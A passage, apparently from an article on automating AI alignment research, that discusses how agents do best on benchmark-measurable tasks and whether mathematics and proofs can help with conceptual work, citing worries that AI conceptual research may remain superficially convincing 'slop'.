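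Agents have so far done best on tasks where a benchmark can measure success. Chen and colleagues chose their ten faults partly for this reason, and cite a warning by Bowkis and colleagues that automated research is more dangerous where flawed human judgement lets errors through. *Can we safely automate alignment research* makes a similar point about conceptual work, which people mostly check by thinking about it. If companies automate only what they can easily measure, benchmark-driven research will grow fastest, and theory could become a smaller share of the field.

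Resolution and RESI hope mathematics offers a way around this. A proof gives an agent another kind of feedback, and AI systems can now do original mathematics. But a correct proof can still be about the wrong thing. Resolution's founders think that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that AI models are still worse at this than the best human researchers. Christiano likewise worries that AI systems' conceptual research may remain "slop" that looks good in the short term. Resolution's agent foundations team, which works largely on finding the right concepts, joined partly to use AI but doesn't know how much it will help.
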